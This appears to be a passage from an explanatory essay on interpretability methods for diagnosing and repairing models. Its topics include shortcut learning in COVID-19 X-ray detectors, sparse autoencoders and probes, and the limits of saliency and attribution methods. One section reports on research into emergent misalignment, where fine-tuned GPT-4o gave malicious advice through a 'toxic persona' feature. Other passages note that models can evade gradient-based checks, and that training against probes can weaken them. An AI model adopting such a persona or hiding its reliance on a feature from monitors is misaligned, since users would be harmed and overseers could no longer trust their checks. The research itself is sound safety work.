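The first term is the usual prediction error. For image *n* and class *k*, yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and pₙₖ is the network's probability. In the second term, Aₙ_d is 1 if the person marked pixel *d* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly that pixel affects the network's log-probabilities. If the derivative is 0.5 at a marked pixel, it adds 0.25 × λ₁ to the loss, while the same derivative at an unmarked pixel adds nothing. The third term keeps the parameters θ small. Engineers have to choose λ₁,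 because a small value lets the network keep using the shortcut and a very large one gives prediction error too little weight in training.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training images the patch's shade revealed the digit, but in the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network classified a little over half of the test digits correctly, and the penalised network nearly all of them. The penalty clearly worked, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew exactly where it was, and the digit was still easy to read without it.

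Schramowski and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations*, include a person in the training process. An expert sees an image, the network's prediction and a heatmap, and marks the misleading region if the prediction is right for the wrong reason. The engineers either add a penalty like the one above or make copies of the image with that region changed but the same label, then retrain the network and repeat the process. In their main example, a network meant to detect disease on sugar beet leaves was partly using the material around the leaves, and plant scientists corrected it.

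Both methods require a shortcut that a person can outline. A difference in contrast or sharpness cannot be outlined because it affects the whole X-ray, including the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses separate networks to detect these two shortcuts in COVID-19 data sets. If the networks detected one, engineers could standardise the images before training, whereas a heatmap highlighting the lungs would give them no reason to do so.

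### Removing a direction from the network's activity

A shortcut that has no fixed place in the image may still have a direction in the network's internal activity. Engineers estimate a concept vector *v* for it, scale the vector to length 1, and replace the activity *h* for each image with

h′ = h − (v · h − m) v

where *m* is the typical value of v · h for images without the shortcut. For example, if v = (1, 0), m = 1 and h = (5, 2), the new activity is (1, 2). Every image now has the same value along *v*, so later layers can't use that direction to tell whether the shortcut is present. The engineers can apply this change to a finished network, without retraining it.

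A simple way to estimate *v* is to subtract the average activity for images without the marker from the average for images with it. In the collection of 1,000 X-rays, though, 90% of the images with the marker show pneumonia, compared with 10% of those without it. If the marker and the disease each add a fixed amount to the activity, the difference between the averages is

marker's effect + 0.8 × pneumonia's effect

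Removing this direction would also remove some of the evidence of pneumonia. Engineers can avoid this problem by adding the marker to copies of the same X-rays and comparing the network's activity with and without it. Adding a marker to an image is easy, but changing how the patient was positioned is much harder. The network may also encode the same shortcut in several directions, so removing one would leave the others in use.

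### One shortcut can replace another

Most data sets contain several shortcuts, and removing one can increase a model's reliance on another. To study this, Li and colleagues (2023) made a collection of pictures of city and country cars for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, in which both the background and a nearby object usually matched the type of car. Methods that reduced a network's reliance on one of these clues often increased its reliance on the other.

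A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can make a model worse. Suppose a network has three clues to pneumonia: a marker that is right 90% of the time, the image edges (85%) and the lungs (80%). If the clues make their mistakes independently, the best way to combine them is to follow the majority. If engineers mask the marker, only two clues remain, and the best rule is to follow the edges whenever they disagree with the lungs. The edges then decide every case. At a new hospital, where the marker and edges are no better than coin flips, the results are as follows:

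| Clues available in training | Accuracy in the original collection | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, edges and lungs | 94% | 65% |
| Edges and lungs | 85% | 50% |
| Lungs only | 80% | 80% |

Masking the marker lowers accuracy at the new hospital from 65% to 50%, even though the engineers correctly identified a shortcut and removed it completely. Before the repair, the lungs and the marker together could outweigh the edges, which are the other shortcut. Accuracy at the new hospital improves only when both shortcuts are gone. The score on the original collection falls with each repair, so an engineer who looked only at that score would reject the best network.

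Real COVID-19 detectors also differ in how well their performance holds up on outside data. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.82 on later patients from the original source and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside data sets. The detectors that DeGrave and colleagues studied scored above 0.99 on internal test images but at most 0.76 on outside images. The comparison isn't exact, because the test images differed. The more stable model also has limited medical value, because it missed about half of the COVID-19 cases at the threshold its developers chose.

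In the other two classifiers, too, other features could take the place of the one that caused the trouble. The horse classifier could rely more on hurdles if engineers removed the copyright tags and retrained it. In the pneumonia records, chronic lung disease and wheezing could carry some of the same information as asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining the model can change the curves for the remaining features. Editing the asthma term without retraining avoids that shift, but an asthmatic who also has chronic lung disease would still get a misleadingly low risk estimate until an expert corrected the lung disease term too.

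Starting from a network trained on more varied images does not reliably prevent these problems. Lapuschkin and colleagues think their neural network ignored the copyright tag partly because it had first learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. But the same network used the padding around pictures to recognise aeroplanes, and the COVID-19 detectors had also been trained first on ImageNet.

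### When only the explanation changes

A penalty on gradients can also produce a clean heatmap without changing what the network relies on. A network can react strongly to a marker while ignoring the tiny changes in brightness that a gradient measures. Suppose *b* is the marker's brightness, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and the marker's contribution to the log-odds of disease is

g(b) = 8 / (1 + exp(−50 (b − 0.5)))

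This function is almost flat near 0 and 1, and jumps from about 0 to about 8 around 0.5. Every real X-ray has *b* at 0 or 1, where the gradient is less than one hundred-millionth, so the penalty is close to zero and a gradient heatmap shows nothing at the marker. But adding the marker still raises the log-odds by 8, enough to change a predicted risk from 2% to about 98%.

A method would detect the jump if it averaged the gradient over many steps between an image without the marker and the same image with it. DeGrave and colleagues used a method of this kind, Expected Gradients, for their saliency maps. After a repair, engineers should therefore not rely on the type of heatmap they used in the penalty. Swapping the markers again would show whether the network still responds to them, and testing it at a hospital where the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis would show whether its predictions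 have improved.

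## Does looking inside a language model help to correct it?

An engineer can mask a marker on an X-ray, but many faults in language models have no fixed place in the input. A model that invents facts may do so in reply to almost any question. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can adjust every parameter, so it may also change behaviour that nobody wanted to change. The examples also don't always make clear what the model should learn.

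Some researchers hope to repair a language model by finding the internal feature that produces a fault and changing only that feature. For this to be worthwhile, the feature must really cause the fault, and changing it must work better than an easier remedy, such as cleaner data or more training. So far, there is better evidence for the first condition than for the second.

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

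In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried such a repair on a classifier that predicted people's occupations from their biographies. The classifier applied a linear formula to the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. As with the first COVID-19 data set, engineers could not have fixed this by rebalancing the data.

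The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activity into features. They then estimated how much each feature *a* contributed to the classifier's success on a biography *x*:

effect of a = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x)

Here *m* is the classifier's error, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct occupation. If switching off a feature lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.6, the error rises from about 0.11 to 0.51, so the feature has an effect of about 0.4. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the researchers approximated the effects with gradients.

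They found 67 features that mattered for the classifier's predictions. They read passages that strongly activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to occupation, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero, a method they call SHIFT, and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

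| Classifier | Matches occupation | Matches gender | Occupation, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time. Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns also show whose accuracy changed. Let *a* be the accuracy for people who fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and *b* the accuracy for everyone else. The classifier matches occupation (a + b)/2 of the time and gender (a + 1 − b)/2 of the time. For the original classifier, *a* ≈ 99% and *b* ≈ 25%. After SHIFT, they are about 93% and 85%. SHIFT therefore lowered accuracy by a few points among people who fit the pattern and raised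 it by about 60 points among those who didn't.

The researchers' judgement worked at least as well as choosing features with the balanced data. When they used that data to choose which 55 features to remove, the classifier's overall accuracy was also 88.5%, but its accuracy in its weakest group was lower, at 62.9%. Removing 55 of the network's individual units, chosen in the same way, raised overall accuracy only to 75.5%.

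But gender is an easy shortcut to remove from text. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, an online response, argues that the task is too simple to validate the method. In its experiment on another language model, a classifier trained on the biased biographies with gender-related words deleted reached 92.7% accuracy on unbiased data, compared with 89% for one trained on unbiased data.

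Engineers have to know that gender is the problem before they can delete the right words. SHIFT could in principle reveal a shortcut that nobody had suspected, but Marks and colleagues did not test this, because they had built the gender shortcut into the data themselves. A harder test would be to give the features to people who did not know which shortcut to look for.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies a similar method to ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, blocking features during fine-tuning. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking an equal number related to death made them worse. The improvement therefore depended on which features the researchers blocked, and can't have come merely from adding a sparse autoencoder. The comparison doesn't show whether removing the artefacts from the text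 would have worked equally well.

### A persona behind broad misbehaviour

In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and law. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance answered "Rob a bank". Fine-tuning on correct advice did not have this effect.

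To find the cause, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased. They then steered the original model with each one, adding a multiple α of the feature's direction *d* to the activity *h*:

h′ = h + αd

They adjusted α for the most promising features so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, then selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

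The strongest of the ten responds to passages in which morally questionable characters speak, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

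Later work supports parts of this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with publicly available parameters. Steering single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases, and brought the rate in misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

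Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction might disrupt its behaviour, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares the persona direction with random ones. It also extracts the persona direction before fine-tuning any model to misbehave. This makes it more likely that the persona is a cause of the misbehaviour, since a direction taken from an already misaligned model might only reflect the misbehaviour.

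Yet the most practical repair that Wang and colleagues report was further fine-tuning, not editing the feature. They fine-tuned the model that had learned to write insecure code on secure code, in 35 steps of four examples each, after which only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal levels after 180 steps. Anyone who knew that the original training examples were bad could try this remedy without a sparse autoencoder.

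The feature was more useful as a warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared on that test when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. An engineer who monitored the feature could have inspected the data sooner. The researchers accept that this was a relatively easy case, since they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. But the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100 when they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions.

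### Using probes to reduce hallucinations

Goodfire has used a model's internal activity as a training signal. A hallucination is a false claim that a language model makes as if it were fact. Checking claims by searching the web is slow and expensive, but a model's activity often contains some information about whether a claim is true. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to use this information to correct Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. Their method works as follows:

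1. One probe finds specific claims in Gemma's answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma writes a correction, or a retraction if it doesn't know the right answer.
3. Two further probes score the corrections and retractions, and the training procedure adjusts Gemma's parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely.

The researchers trained the probes on examples labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model that could search the web. They estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini, compared with about $3,800 with the trained probes.

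The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of the reduction happened while the probes were monitoring Gemma's answers. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the trained model produced about 90 without monitoring. Inserting corrections into an answer as Gemma wrote it prevented another 35, partly because later claims no longer built on earlier mistakes. The corrections and retractions themselves resolved about 13 more, which left 42.

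Training accounts for only part of the benefit. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model had about 31% fewer hallucinations. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web post about the paper, about 25 of those 31 points came from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. Corrections seem to make even an untrained model less likely to hallucinate later in the same answer.

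Without monitoring, the trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not simply avoid making claims. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With corrections inserted, the number of claims fell to 59.1, so making fewer claims may explain a small part of the improvement. A more serious limitation is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training examples and graded the final answers. If Gemini consistently labels certain true claims as false, the probes could learn the same error and the grading would not reveal it.

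The experiment suggests that probes can recover information that is hard to get by asking the model. The researchers had the untrained Gemma write 256 possible corrections for each hallucination, then chose the best using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The probes' choices resolved nearly 15 percentage points more hallucinations. But this is not the narrow repair that researchers had hoped for, because ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, changed the model, and nobody had to identify the mechanism that produces hallucinations.

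Training against an explanation can make it less informative, as with the penalty on gradients. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original Gemma read the text that the model being trained wrote, and ran the scoring probes on the frozen copy. The model could therefore raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its internal activity. The probes still worked about as well as before when the researchers later ran them on the trained model's own activity.

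That result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one kind of fault. In *Don’t Fight Backprop* (2026), a Cognitive Revolution interview about the work, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire acknowledge that such techniques are immature and say developers probably should not use them on the most advanced models yet.

### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) challenges the assumption that engineers should correct a fact in the part of the model where they find it. The study examined 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Been Kim, whose summary of this result appeared earlier, was a co-author.

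To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. In one example, GPT-J reads that the Space Needle is in the city of, and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copy part of the activity from the original run into the noisy one and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

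For instance, if restoring a few layers raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. A high value suggests that the restored layers carry the fact.

The researchers then changed each fact with ROME, a method that edits the parameters of one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of that answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best in layers with high tracing effects. At layer 6, where engineers normally apply ROME to GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

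Those percentages somewhat exaggerate the result. ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. This held even when they designed the edit to resemble tracing as closely as possible.

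Many layers may hold the same fact, and an edit in one may override what the others contribute. Tracing shows which layers carry the information during a normal run, but an engineer needs to know where a change will have the desired effect. Researchers often check an explanation by editing the place where they think a model stores something and treating a change in behaviour as confirmation. If edits elsewhere work equally well, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores it.

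SHIFT largely avoids this problem because the researchers estimated the effect of switching features off and then repaired the classifier by switching features off. Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring activity, whereas ROME rewrites parameters. Hase and colleagues also caution that they studied only simple facts and two fairly small models, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

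### Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task. Their 2025 report describes using them to detect whether someone was asking a model for help with something harmful. The test included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful.

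Researchers compared two kinds of probe on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. A standard linear probe used every value in one layer's activity, while a sparse probe used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. With a single feature, the sparse probe couldn't even fit the training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

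A linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt version of the activity also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Engineers who try to repair a model by switching off features cannot remove information that the features failed to capture. In the occupation study, the autoencoders missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in Pythia's activity.

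Smith and colleagues made research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They also cited other groups' negative results on steering models and removing knowledge from them. They thought most of the successes with clear comparisons came from narrow or artificial tasks. But linear probes also read a model's internal activity, so the findings favoured a simpler method of looking inside a model over sparse autoencoders.

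The sparse probes did help Smith and colleagues quickly find a flaw in their data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before making the main comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the discovery. They think they could have found the flaw by simpler means, given more time.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed good at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against. This study is not fully independent of the previous one, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel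 Nanda worked on both.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that these tests favour probes, because the researchers already knew which concept to look for. Nobody had labelled examples of a "toxic persona" before Wang and colleagues found it, and they report faster progress with a sparse autoencoder than with simpler methods of studying a model's activity. Smith and colleagues still see a use for sparse autoencoders in investigating failures that nobody understands.

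The results helped change the direction of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation. In an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead", because there seems to be no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the team's alternative of choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for those problems.

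The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting, probes and reading the reasoning that a model writes out, and developing something more complicated only after those have failed. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents this as a way to test the work empirically on today's models. By this standard, the repair of the occupation classifier would need to beat word deletion, and steering a model away from a toxic persona would need to beat a few dozen steps of fine-tuning.

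One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can rarely predict how an important breakthrough will be useful, and asks us to imagine Darwin trying to do so before he developed the theory of evolution. This is a fair point about basic research, and the paper does allow work driven by curiosity if researchers limit the time they spend on it and eventually test their ideas on a proxy task. The objection is less convincing as a defence of a repair method, because a repair has an immediate purpose and engineers can test whether it works.

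Researchers at Goodfire have also moved away from sparse autoencoders, but towards a more detailed account of the model's activity. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, McGrath explains that a model may represent numbers along a curve. A sparse autoencoder might split that curve into patches, with one feature that responds most strongly to numbers near five and more weakly to three and seven. An engineer who edited one patch could disrupt how the model handles a few numbers without fixing the underlying fault.

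### Are most neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published a more optimistic argument, reported in Hindustan Times, that neural networks seem opaque largely because researchers have used poor tools and too little imagination. Cammarata thinks one well-known neuron, or individual unit, in an image model detects pointy objects, because it responds to foxes' faces, the fronts of cars, cats' faces and pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Researchers had taken its response to both foxes and cars as evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together.

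Cammarata then returned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while working at OpenAI, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. If those judgements are right, a sample of this size puts the figure for the whole model between about 66% and 74%. It is harder to know whether the judgements are right, because a sufficiently broad label can cover almost any set of examples. A good test would be whether someone who knows only the label can predict how the neuron responds to new text.

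Even a correct label for a neuron might not be enough to repair a model. An engineer who switched off the pointy-object neuron to stop an image model confusing foxes with cars could also affect how it recognises cats. Most behaviours probably also depend on many neurons. If a fault involved ten neurons and each independently had a 70% chance of being readable, the engineer could read all ten less than 3% of the time.

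Nanda also objects that a neuron may play a different role in combination with others, so researchers who understand some of what it does will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons. The most advanced models have millions of neurons, and it is too early to tell whether Cammarata's approach will work on them.

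## When does an explanation give a false picture of the model?

An explanation can misdescribe the model, or it can be correct and people can still draw the wrong lesson from it. Both failures are hard to notice because a wrong explanation often looks as convincing as a right one. (Whether a true account of the model is also true of the world is a separate question, which Oh and Jin raise.)

### Saliency maps that barely depend on the network

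A saliency map that highlights the bird in a photograph can look correct without reflecting how the network works, since a simple program that traces edges would also highlight the bird without using the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests to find out whether popular methods do any better than edge tracing.

The first test was to compute a map for a trained network, replace the network's parameters with random numbers and compute the map again. This was done in stages, from the output down to the input. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a map that reflects learning should change. One of the networks tested was Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs.

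The plain gradient passed this test, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients to find important regions in the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. This method calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures.

In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. Yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. An engineer who saw only that map might have thought the network was working properly.

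Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the input. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. After randomisation, both still showed the outline of the bird, but positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. The outline remained because of the multiplication. A pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero whatever the gradient, so the shape of a white digit on a black background is always visible.

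Defenders of the methods have replied in two ways. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and the correct maps for the random and trained networks could look alike. They therefore built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave clearly different maps for the random ones.

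This shows that Guided Backpropagation does not ignore the network completely. But engineers usually work with ordinary photographs, where they still can't tell from the method's map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method which ignores the model is useless for debugging, but they argue that the randomisation tests can't identify such methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures change. One common measure of similarity between two maps *A* and *B* includes the factor

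(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores, σ_AB is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If both maps are random dots, σ_AB is about zero and so is the factor. A method that printed random dots would therefore get an almost perfect result. Plain gradients are noisy, which may be part of the reason they pass.

Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so a correct map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. In a different test, they covered the highest-scoring parts of an image with blurred patches and measured how quickly the network lost confidence in its answer. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the gradient, as did layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that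 revealed the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Several of these researchers helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they have an interest in the result.

The covering test also has weaknesses. A blurred patch makes the image unlike the training data, and a map that only outlined the main object might do well, because the main object usually matters. These studies suggest that randomisation tests can expose a bad method but can't show that a method is good. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports a narrower version of the original criticism. Every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified did respond to randomisation.

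### Methods that disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens. They applied LIME, an approximation to Shapley values called KernelSHAP, and four gradient methods to models of criminal defendants, loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. For each prediction, they compared the *k* features that two methods scored highest:

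feature agreement = (features in both lists) / k

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. For example, if one method lists age, prior crimes and sex, and another lists prior crimes, age and type of charge, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

On news sentences, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher for the defendants, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because the model had only seven features and each list contained five of them. Two lists chosen at random would have an average agreement of 0.71. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over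 noisy copies of the image) scored individual pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a model computes 3*x* + *y*, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 10. The gradients are 3 and 1, so *x* matters more. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 3 and 10, so *y* matters more. The first method measures the effect of a small change, and the second measures each input's share of the total. Krishna and colleagues found the same division in their data on defendants. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups strongly disagreed.

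Some researchers have tried to remove the disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give more similar explanations. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, combine six methods to explain a language model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease, and judge the result by how stable and sparse it is. Neither property makes an explanation correct; a method that gave every patient the same scores, for example, would be perfectly stable.

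Stability also has a drawback when two inputs carry almost the same information, such as a patient's weight in the morning and in the evening. One training run may produce a model that relies on the first input, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it always ranks one input above the other. It recommends averaging the scores over many models, which makes them stable but gives similar inputs similar scores, so they no longer show which input matters more. The average also describes the whole collection of models, but a hospital may be using only one of them.

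### What a score can't reveal

Shapley values and integrated gradients have a more basic limitation, even when calculated exactly. Both are "complete", meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image or the average of the training data.

Consider a model with one input *x*, where f(0) = 0, f(0.9) = 2 and f(1) = 1, with straight lines between these points. If the baseline is 0, the score at x = 1 has to be f(1) − f(0) = +1, because there is no other input to share the difference. A positive score seems to mean that the output rises with *x*. But between 0.9 and 1 the output falls from 2 to 1, a slope of −10. Other models get the same score while behaving quite differently near x = 1:

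| Output at x = 0, 0.9 and 1 | Score at x = 1 | Slope just below x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 1 | +1 | −10 |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0 | −10 |

The score depends on the two ends of the path from the baseline, but a user who wants to know about small changes needs the slope at one end. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that no way of reading the scores can solve this problem.

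Suppose a user wants to decide between two claims about how the output changes when one input varies within a small range, for instance that it rises or that it falls. The user may apply any rule to the scores. Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of accepting the first claim among all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is its lowest chance of rejecting the first claim among all models for which the second is true. For any complete and linear method,

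specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, so it already reaches this limit. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. The theorem also requires a baseline that includes values outside the small range and models flexible enough to bend there, as ordinary neural networks are.

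The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues generalises the table. They hold the model's behaviour fixed within the small range and change it elsewhere to give the score any value they choose. They can therefore construct a rising model and a falling model with identical scores, so no rule based on the scores can distinguish them.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanations of real models might be wrong less often. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the average case, using the models f(x) = axⁿ − x with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when *a* is above 0.5. If the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when *a* is above 2.5. The score therefore has the wrong sign whenever *a* is between 0.5 and 2.5, about 30% of the time. Their general result is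 that the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time, but the printed statement omits a condition on the average of the baseline inputs. With a single baseline input of 0.8, for example, the sign would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per data set, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They then checked whether they could use the scores to predict which way to change an input, or whether the network was sensitive to it. SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

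Shapley values correctly divide up the difference between a prediction and the average, and a defender can say that they were never supposed to measure slopes. But people use them for other purposes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival. A score of zero can go with a steep slope, though, as in the last row of the table.

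The theorem also applies to Expected Gradients, which DeGrave's group used on the COVID-19 detectors, so the marker swaps remain the best evidence that those maps were right. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct tests in general. Suppose that a model's output can't change by more than its input does, and that an engineer wants to know whether raising one input by up to 5% can move the output from zero to at least 1%. If it can, the output must differ from zero over at least a fifth of that range. A test at a random value in the range therefore has at least a 20% chance of revealing the effect, and ten such tests have at least an 89% chance. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may act together.

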